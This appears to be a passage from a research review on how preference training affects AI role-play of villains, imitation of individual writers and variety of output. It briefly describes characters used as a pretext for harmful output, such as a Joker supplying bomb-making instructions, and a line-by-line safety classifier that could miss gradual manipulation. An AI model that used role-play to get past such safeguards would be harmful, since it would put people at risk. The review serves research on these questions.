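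Their results suggest another explanation for the few-shot gains in YNTP-100. Four days of Dana's replies show a model both how Dana writes and how people answer questions in this game. Researchers could separate the two by giving the model another participant's replies instead, with the same instructions. If length similarity rose just as much, that would suggest the gain came more from seeing how people answer in the game than from seeing how Dana writes.

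## Tests of aligned models playing characters and simulating people

A model that fails to sound like a particular person may have too little information about them. Researchers can rule this out by giving the model a full description of a character and a scene to act in. If it still plays the part badly, missing context in the prompt isn't the reason, though the preference pairs used to train it may still have lacked context.

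### Heroes, egoists and villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 versions of leading chatbots on 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt told the model it was an expert actor, then gave it the character's profile and the scene.

| Level | Characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Virtuous and selfless, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
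| 2. Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists | Put their own interests first, without necessarily wishing harm | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | Set out to hurt people or cause chaos, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

A language-model judge listed each lapse from character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. If D is the sum of these ratings, M is the highest one and T is the number of turns the character speaks, then

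score = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × M + 0.15 × T

In one scene, Queen Maeve, who gets her way through charm and deceit, confronts a paranoid king. In Claude Opus 4.1's version, she gives away a valuable secret (5 points) and snarls with rage (3 points), so her score before the bonus for turns is 5 − 4 − 0.5 = 0.5. In GLM-4.6's version, the judge found one reckless provocation (4 points), so her score before the bonus is 2.6.

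Most of the decline came between the second and third levels. Scores fell by 0.43 points from well-meaning to selfish characters, but by only 0.09 from selfish to malicious ones. The pattern was the same whether the prompt used the first or third person, and letting models reason before answering didn't help.

Characters with negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains' negative traits, hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) had the highest penalties. Yi and colleagues argue that these traits conflict with what safety training teaches. But the 23 villains labelled loyal had a penalty of 3.74, and even loyal heroes had a higher penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33). There is no obvious reason why safety training would suppress loyalty, so something else must also make characters hard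 to play.

General chatbot rankings didn't predict the villain scores. In the Arena, a public leaderboard of general chatbot ability, Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first, but it ranked 14th at playing villains. GLM-4.6 ranked tenth in the Arena and first at playing villains. Across all 18 entries, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.02.

Yi and colleagues suggest that strong safety alignment causes the Claude models' low villain scores, but their other figures support this explanation less well. Between the second and third levels, Qwen3-Max's score fell by 0.65 and Grok 4's by 0.56, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.48) or Claude Opus 4.1's (0.45). The study also includes no base models. Villains may be hard to play because they are rare in fiction (only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection) or because a convincing schemer is harder to write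 than a kind character.

### What changed between SFT and DPO

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, compared a model before and after preference training. They first examined three things that might make a character hard to play: whether the character is already famous, whether the profile is a set of labelled fields or continuous prose, and whether the character is moral. They wrote profiles with the same 28 fields for 109 characters from films, series and games and for 102 invented ones. They used GPT-4o's ratings to divide the characters into 106 moral and 105 immoral ones.

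Five open models then played the characters in single-question interviews and in 18-turn scenes with three characters each. Fame and format made little difference to the scores, but the characters' moral disposition mattered for every model. In the scenes, models scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower when at least two of the three characters were immoral. DeepSeek-v3.2 had the largest drop, from 44.8 to 35.6. The gap in the interviews is harder to interpret because one of the five interview scores measures toxicity control, which could penalize a model for playing a villain faithfully.

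To check that disposition was the cause, Jun and colleagues had a language model reverse the morals in each profile while keeping details such as name and age. Making moral characters immoral lowered two models' scene scores by 20 and 22 points, but making immoral characters moral raised them by only 2 to 3.5. If only morality had changed, both shifts should have been close to the original gap of 8 or 9 points. The moral characters may have become incoherent when rewritten as villains, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

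Jun and colleagues then tested the alignment stage by running the scenes with copies of OLMo 3.1 32B saved after SFT, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics. Fidelity is the judge's score for how well the story reflects the profiles. The overall score averages fidelity with scores for human-like behaviour and storyline.

| Copy of the model | Fidelity, moral casts | Fidelity, immoral casts | Overall, moral casts | Overall, immoral casts |
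|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 15.9 | 13.4 | 19.7 | 15.4 |
| After DPO | 16.7 | 7.0 | 25.4 | 17.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 7.6 | 26.8 | 20.3 |

DPO almost halved fidelity to character for immoral casts and slightly raised it for moral ones. The immoral casts' overall score still rose, because the judge rated their storylines much higher.

This is good evidence that preference training can weaken a persona even when the prompt describes it in detail. But it comes from one model family, and the DPO stage introduced new data as well as a new method. Human raters confirmed the gap between moral and immoral characters in two other models, but they didn't rate these versions of OLMo. The result also doesn't show whether including villains' profiles in the preference pairs would have prevented the loss. Only persona-conditioned training can test that.

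The loss was uneven within each character. As scenes included more immoral characters, scores for goals and morals fell most, while scores for personality traits such as extraversion stayed fairly stable.

Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RoleCDE*, found a similar pull towards conventional values in nearly 24,000 dilemmas. In one, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor breach that would delay an urgent shipment. Of 17 models, 12 took the ethical side more often than the role's side. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the role's side 13% of the time and GPT-4.1 59%. But GPT-4o had written the role's values to oppose the ethical ones, and many real compliance officers would report the breach. So an ethical choice here is weaker evidence that the model broke character than it would be if it were playing Joffrey.

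### Predicting what people do

Nobody can check what Joffrey would really have said, but psychology experiments record what people really did. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts from 208,021 participants, with about 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones. A model read the transcript up to each response and gave a probability for what the person did next. The measure of fit is

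misfit = the average of −log(probability of the person's actual response)

A response to which the model assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one at 10% adds 2.30. The best model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, averaged 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21%.

Base models matched people more closely than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The differences were small, with average effect sizes of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. The difference grew across generations of Qwen's instruction-tuned models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

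Greater certainty could explain part of this. Suppose people press the first key 60% of the time, and a base model gives the two keys probabilities of 60% and 40%. If training sharpens these to 98% and 2%, the misfit rises from 0.67 to 1.58. Accuracy stays at 60%, because the first key still has the higher probability. Binz and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on experiments with a fixed set of choices, and the post-trained models were less accurate too. Training must sometimes have changed which response had the highest probability, which sharpening alone can't do.

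Adding the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results to the prompt hardly helped, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. This was also true of base models, so post-training can't have caused it. The transcripts already contained the participant's earlier responses, so a description may have had little to add. Schwager and colleagues similarly found that a user's past replies helped much more than a biography.

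Further training can also make a model respond more like people do. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on responses from psychology experiments, fitted people's responses better on tasks it hadn't been trained on, with an average effect size of 0.28. As with SFT on human answers, the effect of the training depends on what the model learns to imitate.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on how well their predictions correlated with people's choices, and found an exception to the base models' advantage. Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons in games with several rounds, such as bargaining, but post-trained models won 57 of 71 in games played only once and 62 of 90 in choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment moves predictions towards how people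 ought to act, which works until players start retaliating and building reputations. When both models were told that the player was selfish or emotional, base models still won at least 94% of those comparisons.

*SimBench* (2025) is more favorable to post-training. It tested how well 45 models could predict the way groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, on a scale where 0 matches guessing that answers split evenly and 100 is perfect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8, and the best base model scored 15.9. Instruction tuning improved predictions most where people agreed and made them worse where people disagreed most, as expected from sharpening. Part of the tuned models' lead may come from how the predictions were obtained, because tuned models could state percentages in words while the base models' answers came from next-token probabilities. The base models also had no transcript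 of earlier responses to continue, and continuing text is what they do best.

Developers use simulated users to train assistants, so poor simulations of people can make those assistants worse. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that assistants prompted to act as users simulate them less well than models trained on real users' messages. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), people preferred an assistant trained with a purpose-built user model 57% of the time over one trained with a chatbot playing the user.

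### Safety limits and loss of style

A safety limit stops a model from writing harmful content, whichever character it is playing. Stylistic loss, such as turning Dana's "ya prob" into "Yes, most likely", changes how a character speaks without preventing any harm. *The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Joker supplies detailed bomb-making instructions in one reply and explains his villainous philosophy in another. A model that refuses to write the first reply is less faithful to the Joker, but its developers probably want it to refuse. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, lists avoiding dangerous or harmful actions among its aims.

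Low villain scores can reflect either kind of loss, or neither. Claude's version of Maeve and the king contained insults, shoving and physical threats, but it lost the characters' cunning. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises deception more than aggression, but they didn't test this. In *SimBench*, even the best models did very badly on questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, but they did just as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, so the low scores may not reflect a safety limit.

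Jun and colleagues provide more direct evidence that much of the loss isn't needed for safety. Their decoding method, which strengthens the immoral parts of a profile, raised Qwen3-8B's fidelity for immoral casts from 6.4 to 14.4. The share of immoral characters' lines that a safety classifier flagged rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so most of the recovered fidelity was in lines the classifier did not flag. However, the classifier checked one line at a time, so it could miss a character who gradually talks a user into something harmful.

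Developers still have good reason to accept some loss of fidelity in harmful characters. Bomb-making instructions work just as well when the Joker gives them, and a developer can't tell a novelist from someone using the character as a pretext. Training a model to play villains more convincingly can also make it less safe in general. When Tang and colleagues raised the share of villains' dialogue in a model's training data from 0% to 50%, its scores for role knowledge and style rose, but its scores on questions about bias and offensive language fell. The questions were multiple-choice, so the lower scores show weaker judgement rather than more harmful output. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 models to play one role each and found that safety declined, particularly for villains. In *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), just reading dark stories made most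 models less accurate on moral questions.

These reasons apply to characters whose words could do harm outside the story. They don't justify the steepest fall in Yi and colleagues' scores, which came with the egoists. A selfish uncle in a comic novel is no danger to the reader, and a model that makes him considerate only makes the novel less funny.

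## Experiments that give preference training a persona or a context

The OLMo models that played villains became less faithful to their characters during DPO, even though their prompts included full character profiles. Including profiles in the preference pairs might have prevented this. Several experiments add a persona or some other context to the training data, but only a few compare the result with the same training without the added context.

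### A narrow default and a weak response to instructions

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) measures two losses separately, because a model that writes formally by default may still write casually when asked. In default collapse, a model almost always takes one side, such as formal over casual, when the prompt doesn't specify one. In steerability loss, it keeps taking that side even when the prompt asks for the other. For a user who wants casual replies, steerability loss is the more serious problem.

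The experiments used 2,953 multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question had two reasonable answers, which expressed opposite sides of a cultural value. For each of six values, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model towards each side, then tested all twelve copies on questions they had held back. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for each side, and as recognised only if the model could match the description of each side to the right answer.

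The table gives average results for Llama 3.1:

| Share of questions | Before training | After SFT towards one side | After extra training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After SFT, the model gave the answer of the side it was trained on, even when the prompt asked for the other. The extra training taught it only to recognise which answer fits which side. This made it respond to instructions again while keeping most of its default, so a developer can restore steerability without giving up a chosen default. The recognition questions were worded like the steering instructions, so the recovery may have looked easier than it would be elsewhere.

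DPO also caused both losses. In GPT-4.1 mini, the default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability depended on β (given here in the usual convention, which is the inverse of the paper's). The model still followed both instructions on more than 80% of questions with β = 2, but on fewer than 25% with β = 0.05, which is within the usual range for DPO.

RLHF on Llama moved the default to the trained side on 52% of questions at β = 0.2 and on 86% to 96% at β = 0.02 or lower. Steerability fell during training at every β. These figures are less reliable because, by the end of training, the models put an average of at most 41% of their probability on the two answer letters. Disagreement among the simulated raters did little to prevent these effects. At the lowest β, a 75% majority produced the same collapse as unanimous labels, and a 55% majority still moved the default to 70%.

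Dierking and colleagues ran each method separately rather than in sequence. Their results therefore show that SFT, DPO and RLHF can each cause both losses, but not which stage causes them in an ordinary chatbot. GPT-4.1 mini was also a finished assistant before the experiment.

The losses were much smaller in free writing, which is closer to Dana's case. Llama's score for the untrained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12 after SFT, on a scale where 7 means the model fully argued for the requested side and 4 means it stayed neutral. Copies that almost never picked that side's answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words. The questions also concern values, and a model might stop following an instruction about values but still be able to write casually.

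### Judges that take the context into account

The idea of adding context to preference training has an earlier version in reward models. Pitis and colleagues split the error of a reward model into two parts. Let g be the true difference in reward between two replies, and let ĝ(z) be the model's estimate of it in context z. If the true context is c and the model assumes c′, then

|g − ĝ(c′)| ≤ |g − ĝ(c)| + |ĝ(c) − ĝ(c′)|

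The first term on the right is the error that remains when the model is given the correct context, and the second is the error added by assuming the wrong one. Suppose the casual reply is better for Dana by 2 points. A reward model given her context estimates 1.5, and one given the context of a formal writer estimates −1. The second estimate is off by 3, of which 2.5 comes from the wrong context.

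To test whether reward models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts, each with two answers and two contexts that favour different answers. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student on a nutrition course should prefer the answer about vitamins, while a student in a business competition should prefer the one about sales.

Without the context, every model did about as well as guessing. When the context described the student's situation, a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 75% of the time, the same as GPT-4 Turbo. After training on such pairs, the small model reached 96%. People agreed with the labels 95% of the time, which suggests that the contexts were easy to interpret and that most of the untrained models' errors came from failing to use them.

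Some models did not follow even blunt instructions. Pitis and colleagues told them to rate poor answers higher, which should have reversed their choices. On ordinary chat data, the small reward model's choices still matched the original human preference 65% of the time before the training and 52% after it. Adding only a line about Dana to a judge's prompt may therefore change few of the labels.

When no description of a person is available, a model can sometimes infer one from their choices. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo guess each one from a sample of that user's choices. The trained reward model predicted the user's other preferences 76% of the time with a profile guessed from 32 choices, 80% with the true profile, and 53% with no profile.

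These experiments test judges, and a chatbot trained with a better judge still has to learn to use the context when it writes.

### Adding a persona to ordinary preference pairs

Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, introduced a method called Persona Tailoring. They showed a 405-billion-parameter Llama model a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers, and asked for a one-sentence description of a user who would prefer the chosen answer, then of one who would prefer the rejected answer. When asked which answer a described user would prefer, GPT-4o picked the intended one 91% of the time.

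In BeaverTails, a set of advice questions, the user descriptions paired with chosen answers often contained words like "meticulous", while those paired with rejected answers contained "concise" and "to-the-point". Three doctoral students rated both kinds of user as about equally plausible, but thought the users paired with rejected answers were somewhat less common. Readers who like short answers are therefore a real minority in this data, and ordinary DPO trains against their preference.

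Balepur and colleagues next trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT and then DPO, adding to each prompt the persona of a user who would prefer the chosen answer. They trained the comparison model with ordinary DPO and gave it a persona only when it generated answers. This model could ignore the persona completely, as when it advised a user who doesn't drink to hire a bartender.

A judge model compared the two models' answers for how well they fitted the persona. The table gives the share of comparisons that the persona-trained model won, leaving out ties:

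| Data | Common preferences | Uncommon preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Advice questions (BeaverTails) | 63% | 67% |
| Assistant conversations (HH-RLHF) | 56% | 70% |
| Memory aids for vocabulary | 62% | 55% |

"Common" personas came from chosen answers and "uncommon" ones from rejected answers. The persona-trained model won in every case, even though its training never included the uncommon personas. Balepur and colleagues conclude that ordinary DPO adapts to some common needs but rarely to uncommon ones. However, the advantage for uncommon preferences comes mostly from HH-RLHF, and the memory aids show the reverse. The judge also agreed with two of the researchers about fit only 62% of the time.

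Personas entered both SFT and DPO, so this comparison doesn't isolate preference training. Another result suggests DPO accounted for much of the effect. On the advice questions, Balepur and colleagues compared the model after each stage with a prompted model that had no persona, using only answers with the same number of sentences. After SFT with personas, the trained model won 38% of comparisons on fit and lost 33%. After DPO, it won 78% and lost 2%. Here preference training greatly strengthened the model's response to a persona, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method itself weakens personas.

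Eight students also wrote 144 personas and rated answers for those personas. The persona-trained model's answers fitted the personas clearly better on the advice questions and slightly better on HH-RLHF.

Tailoring answers to a persona can lower their general quality. On HH-RLHF, the judge preferred the general quality of answers from an ordinary DPO model that had seen no persona over that of the tailored answers, 49% to 25%. When both models saw the persona, the persona-trained model did slightly better on quality, so the loss seems to come from serving a particular reader rather than from the training. The persona-trained model also treats every persona as relevant and harmless, which a user can exploit to get biased or inaccurate answers.

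All these personas describe the reader. Learning that Dana likes short answers helps a model write to her much more than it helps the model imitate her writing.

### What separates the chosen answer from the rejected one

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation*, instead gave the persona to the model that writes the replies. Their data came from chats in which each speaker had a short profile, with lines such as "I have a dog named pedro." They first used SFT to train a model to pick the relevant profile line and reply in keeping with the profile. They then applied DPO, with the human speaker's reply as the chosen answer and a reply the model wrote without the profile as the rejected answer. During DPO, the prompt included the profile for both answers.

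The consistency score in the table comes from a model that checks whether a reply follows from the profile or contradicts it. Entropy measures how varied the wording is.

| Training | Consistency, GPT-2 | Consistency, Llama 3.1 8B | Entropy, GPT-2 | Entropy, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT stage only | 0.521 | 0.641 | 6.58 | 7.12 |
| SFT stage, then DPO on pairs | 0.811 | 0.909 | 6.93 | 7.27 |
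| Imitating the human replies, without pairs | 0.476 | 0.442 | 6.42 | 5.73 |

DPO raised consistency and slightly raised variety in wording. The last row is close to a test of what the rejected answers contribute, since it uses the same human replies without them. On these scores, learning from the contrast between the human replies and the rejected answers worked much better than imitating the human replies alone.

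The consistency score exaggerates the gain, though. Li and colleagues used the same score to decide when to stop training, and a model can raise it by reciting its profile. In the paper's example, a veterinarian with a dog mentions living in Florida. The trained Llama replies that it loves Florida, has a dog named Pedro, and asks whether the other person has a pet. Two human annotators rated 100 replies for consistency on a scale with a maximum of 3, and scored the full method at 2.82 and the best Llama-based alternative at 2.69. Neither the human ratings nor the automatic score measured whether the replies sounded like the person.

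Including a persona in the prompt isn't enough if the chosen and rejected answers use it equally well. *PersoDPO* (Afzoon, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) included a persona in every prompt and trained a small Qwen model in two ways. In the plain DPO version, the chosen answer had the required file format and the rejected one didn't. That model scored 0.29 for closeness to the persona, no better than untrained open models. The second version, whose pairs also reflected automatic scores for persona and coherence, scored 0.44. The comparison is weak evidence for the new method because the plain pairs weren't selected for their use of the persona, but it illustrates how DPO ignores parts of the prompt that don't affect which answer is chosen.

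In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) deliberately made the rejected answers bland. The task was to rewrite neutral Chinese sentences in the style of eight fictional characters. The prompt to a 1.7-billion-parameter model listed the character's typical words, punctuation and other features of their style, and the model planned the rewrite before writing it. To get a rejected answer, Zhu removed the typical words from the prompt and ran the SFT model again. The result kept the meaning but lost much of the character's vocabulary.

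In the table, "valid style" counts a rewrite's style score as zero if the rewrite changes the original meaning too much. A language model gave the persona ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Meaning kept | Style | Valid style | Persona rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with planning | 0.897 | 0.656 | 0.610 | 2.79 |
| The same model after DPO | 0.878 | 0.730 | 0.632 | 3.14 |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.883 | 0.580 | 0.537 | 3.80 |
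| GLM-4.7, a much larger model, with a prompt | 0.614 | 0.958 | 0.194 | 4.92 |

DPO raised the style score by 0.074 but valid style by only 0.022, so some of the added style came with a loss of meaning. The persona rating also rose but stayed far below GLM-4.7's.

Much of the gap between the DPO model and GLM-4.7 arises because the judge tended to reward a character's famous vocabulary, even when it replaced the message. In one test, the neutral sentence says that the speaker has no special plans for the weekend and will keep training. GLM-4.7 turned this into a speech about the power of rock, the study of alchemy and a contract with the character's homeland. The DPO model kept the message and added a few restrained words, roughly "merely" and "that is all". Human ratings of naturalness were much closer, at 3.02 out of 5 for GLM-4.7 and 2.83 for the DPO model.

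That doesn't explain why ordinary SFT also got a higher persona rating, since it had the same word list and kept the meaning. Zhu attributes this to the planning step, which may make the rewrites sound deliberate and less spontaneous than direct imitation. This is plausible but untested, because the study gives no persona ratings for a version without planning. DPO can't have caused the gap, because the gap was wider before DPO. But the preference pairs may have limited how much DPO could narrow it, since they differed mainly in vocabulary, which is only part of a character.

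DPO can also learn from the wrong difference between the chosen and rejected answers. When Zhu let each answer keep its own written plan, the model soon told every pair apart, but valid style didn't improve. It improved only when both answers in a pair shared the same plan, so that only the rewrite differed.

### A persona as the new default

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used DPO to change an assistant's character permanently. They described each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones, in about ten first-person statements. The chosen answers came from a larger model that read the statements and answered prompts in character. The rejected answers came from the model in training, which answered the same prompts without the statements. After DPO, they added SFT on text in which the new character described itself or talked to a copy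 of itself.

The training could change an answer's style without changing its substance. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama 3.1 8B replied that it couldn't help. The nonchalant version also declined, but it opened with "Honestly" and called steroids "pretty serious stuff". DPO can evidently teach a casual style when the chosen answers are casual.

Maiya and colleagues then told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Models given a persona only through a prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant, while models trained on a persona mostly kept it. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, the user wrote "Tell me more," and the trained model wrote the next reply. A classifier scored how recognisable the persona was, from 0 to 1. The three models scored 0.66 to 0.84 after DPO alone and 0.86 to 0.95 after the extra SFT.

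That persistence suits a company that wants a stable character, but not a tool that has to write as Dana in one message and as a retired judge in the next. In the second test, the conversation contained an example of another style, and the model kept its trained persona anyway. Maiya and colleagues didn't test whether their sarcastic model could still write as somebody else on request, so it's unknown whether the new default made the model harder to steer.

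The three models also became more alike as each moved away from its old default towards the same new one. Their rankings of about 150 character traits, such as "formal" and "supportive", had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the same "loving" persona.

In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used SFT without preference pairs to train an assistant to adapt its style to the user. They rewrote the user's side of existing conversations in the styles of invented people and generated new assistant replies to match. The model that wrote those replies was given the persona, but the training examples left it out, so the trained assistant had to infer the style from the user's messages. It adapted its replies to users more closely than a model trained on the original conversations. Restyling the user messages without generating new replies made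 the assistant worse at following instructions.

Their rewriting model lengthened messages for personas who write at length but barely shortened them for personas who, like Dana, write briefly. Training data meant to supply a terse writer's context may therefore supply a wordier writer's.

### Repair or redirection

Persona Tailoring and the recognition training suggest that including context in training can repair a model's response to context. But preference training still isn't neutral about style, because the optimal model exaggerates small differences in reward within each context. Suppose Dana writes casually 80% of the time, and raters who know her prefer the casual reply for her 80% of the time. If the start model is given her messages and also writes casually 80% of the time, the optimal model at β = 0.1 writes a formal reply for her about once in 4 million replies. It no longer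 sounds like the average user, but it greatly exaggerates Dana's casual style.

None of these experiments shows that ordinary preference training weakened a persona and that context then restored it. Balepur and colleagues found that ordinary DPO left a model poor at using personas, but they didn't report how well it used them before DPO, so the training may have damaged that ability or failed to build it. Dierking and colleagues tracked a loss and a recovery in the same model, but they caused the loss with SFT and measured choices between values. Nobody has yet studied the style of a real person's messages by running the same preference training with and without information about the writer.

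## Experiments that change preference training to keep variety

If preference training makes a model's writing less varied through its objective or its data, changing either should restore some variety, even when the model learns nothing about who is writing. Several groups have tried this, and most got more varied text, but they mainly measured variety in meaning or vocabulary rather than style.

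### A separate weight for variety

Slocum and colleagues split the standard objective's KL penalty in two, which is possible because a KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus an entropy. The entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over whole answers, and the cross-entropy is high when the model favours answers that the start model rarely writes. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives each part its own weight:

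objective = average reward + α × entropy(π) − β × cross-entropy(π, π_ref)

Here α is the weight on variety, not the strength of typicality bias. When α equals β, this is the standard objective. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to the only alternative, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

A higher α reduces the majority's advantage. Unlike a higher β, it does not tie the model more closely to the start model. The table applies the formula to the dinner invitation, with β = 0.1 and 60% of raters preferring the formal reply. In the middle column, the start model writes both replies equally often. In the last column, Dana's messages are in the prompt, and the start model writes the casual reply 99% of the time.

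| α | Formal replies, writer unknown | Casual replies, with Dana's messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 98% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 57% |
| 1 | 60% | 51% |

Raising α restores the minority's style when the writer is unknown, but here it makes the model imitate Dana less accurately. It moves every choice towards an even split, including one the model had mostly right. If training had already made her casual reply rare, a higher α would make it more common, but never more than half of the replies.

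Mahapatra's entropy reward applies to single tokens during pre-training, while SPL's applies to whole answers during preference training. This matters because one unlikely token can spoil the rest of an answer. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The DPO model often called the doctor Amelia. Sampling it at a temperature of 1.4 produced more names but also many strings that weren't words. SPL with α at twice β produced similar variety with much less damage.

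They also generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. SPL had a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO at higher temperatures on all nine pairs, and it beat every sampling method they tried on six.

The drawback is clearest in mathematics, where even a mild setting (α at 1.1 times β) made single answers worse. On easy school problems, the share of correct first attempts fell from 34% to 24%. But on hard problems, where the model could try 128 times, the share it solved at least once rose from 49% to 58%, so variety helps someone who can check many answers.

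Slocum and colleagues mainly measured variety in meaning, viewpoint and content. They also had GPT-4o mini rate variety in "surface form", but a single question covered both the organisation and the style of an answer, and the model often rated low-quality text as less varied.

The experiment is good evidence that the objective can control variety, since the models learned from the same preferences. It is weaker evidence that the objective caused the original loss of variety, because the exponent β/α also flattens the starting model's output distribution. SPL would therefore increase variety even if SFT had reduced it.

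### Rare winners and common losers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are selected. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. A threshold, ρ, defines two pools. With ρ = 30%, the upper pool holds the answers in the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores, and the lower pool holds those in the bottom 30%. The rarest answer in the upper pool becomes the chosen answer, and the most common answer in the lower pool becomes the rejected one.

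Suppose the model's replies to the dinner invitation include these:

| Reply | Reward | How often the model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for the kind invitation! I'd be delighted." | 10 | 40% |
| "I'd love to. What time should I arrive?" | 9 | 20% |
| "count me in, bringing dessert" | 8 | 2% |
| "Thank you for your message." | 4 | 15% |
| "ya prob, what time" | 2 | 1% |

The scores span 8 points, so the upper pool starts at 7.6 and the lower pool ends at 4.4. DPO using the best and worst answers would choose the delighted reply and reject "ya prob, what time". DivPO chooses "count me in, bringing dessert" and rejects "Thank you for your message." DivPO doesn't reject Dana's reply, but it can't choose it either, because it adds variety only among answers the reward model scores highly, and Dana's reply ranks last.

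In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. The table shows the number of different words across 16 lists. The win rate is how often the reward model preferred a trained model's list to the original model's.

| Training | Different words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 68% |
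| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 40% |

DPO and DivPO drew on the same pool of generated answers and used the same loss function, but DPO reduced variety while DivPO, at ρ = 30%, increased it. This is strong evidence that the choice of training pairs affects variety, at least for word lists. Neither method added information about a writer, so missing context isn't needed to explain the drop in variety in this task.

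The paper's headline figure, a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO, comes from these word lists. When Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model write full stories from the lists, the number of different words rose by only 15%, from 708 to 814. Because that model had never been trained with DivPO, the test couldn't show whether DivPO changes prose style. In the paper's example, "The City of Lost Sounds", all four DPO stories shown and three of the four DivPO stories open by naming the city in nearly the same phrase.

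When the models invented people, an average of 54% of the names, cities and jobs were distinct after online training with DivPO, compared with 9% after online training with DPO. The reward model's scores were almost the same for both methods.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) criticizes DivPO for defining variety by surface features, such as word counts and the probability of an answer. Its own method, DQO, trains for variety in meaning. An earlier method, from *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024), compares groups of answers instead of single ones and produced fiction more varied in both vocabulary and meaning.

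### Recovering answers from the base model

DivPO can't choose an answer that the assistant has stopped writing. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, therefore collected answers from the base model too. Their method, ReDiPO, takes 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the assistant. The assistant rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, keeping the subject, and filters remove unsafe or poor ones. Each remaining answer gets a distinctiveness score:

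distinctiveness = 1 − its highest cosine similarity to any other answer

The researchers pair answers with similar reward scores, mark the more distinctive one in each pair as chosen, and train the assistant on these pairs with ordinary DPO. Matching the rewards makes the model less likely to learn quality differences instead of variety.

They tested the models on prompts with many valid answers and counted the meaningfully different ones among ten:

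| Model | Base | Assistant | After DPO | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

In Samuel and colleagues' tests, ReDiPO raised variety by 134%, 33% and 44%, while DivPO changed it by 0%, −6% and −4%. They trained on a broad set of prompts and tested on different ones, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested DivPO on the same narrow tasks and counted words or names. The two DivPO results therefore don't necessarily contradict each other, but the weaker one suggests that DivPO's gains may not carry over to ordinary use.

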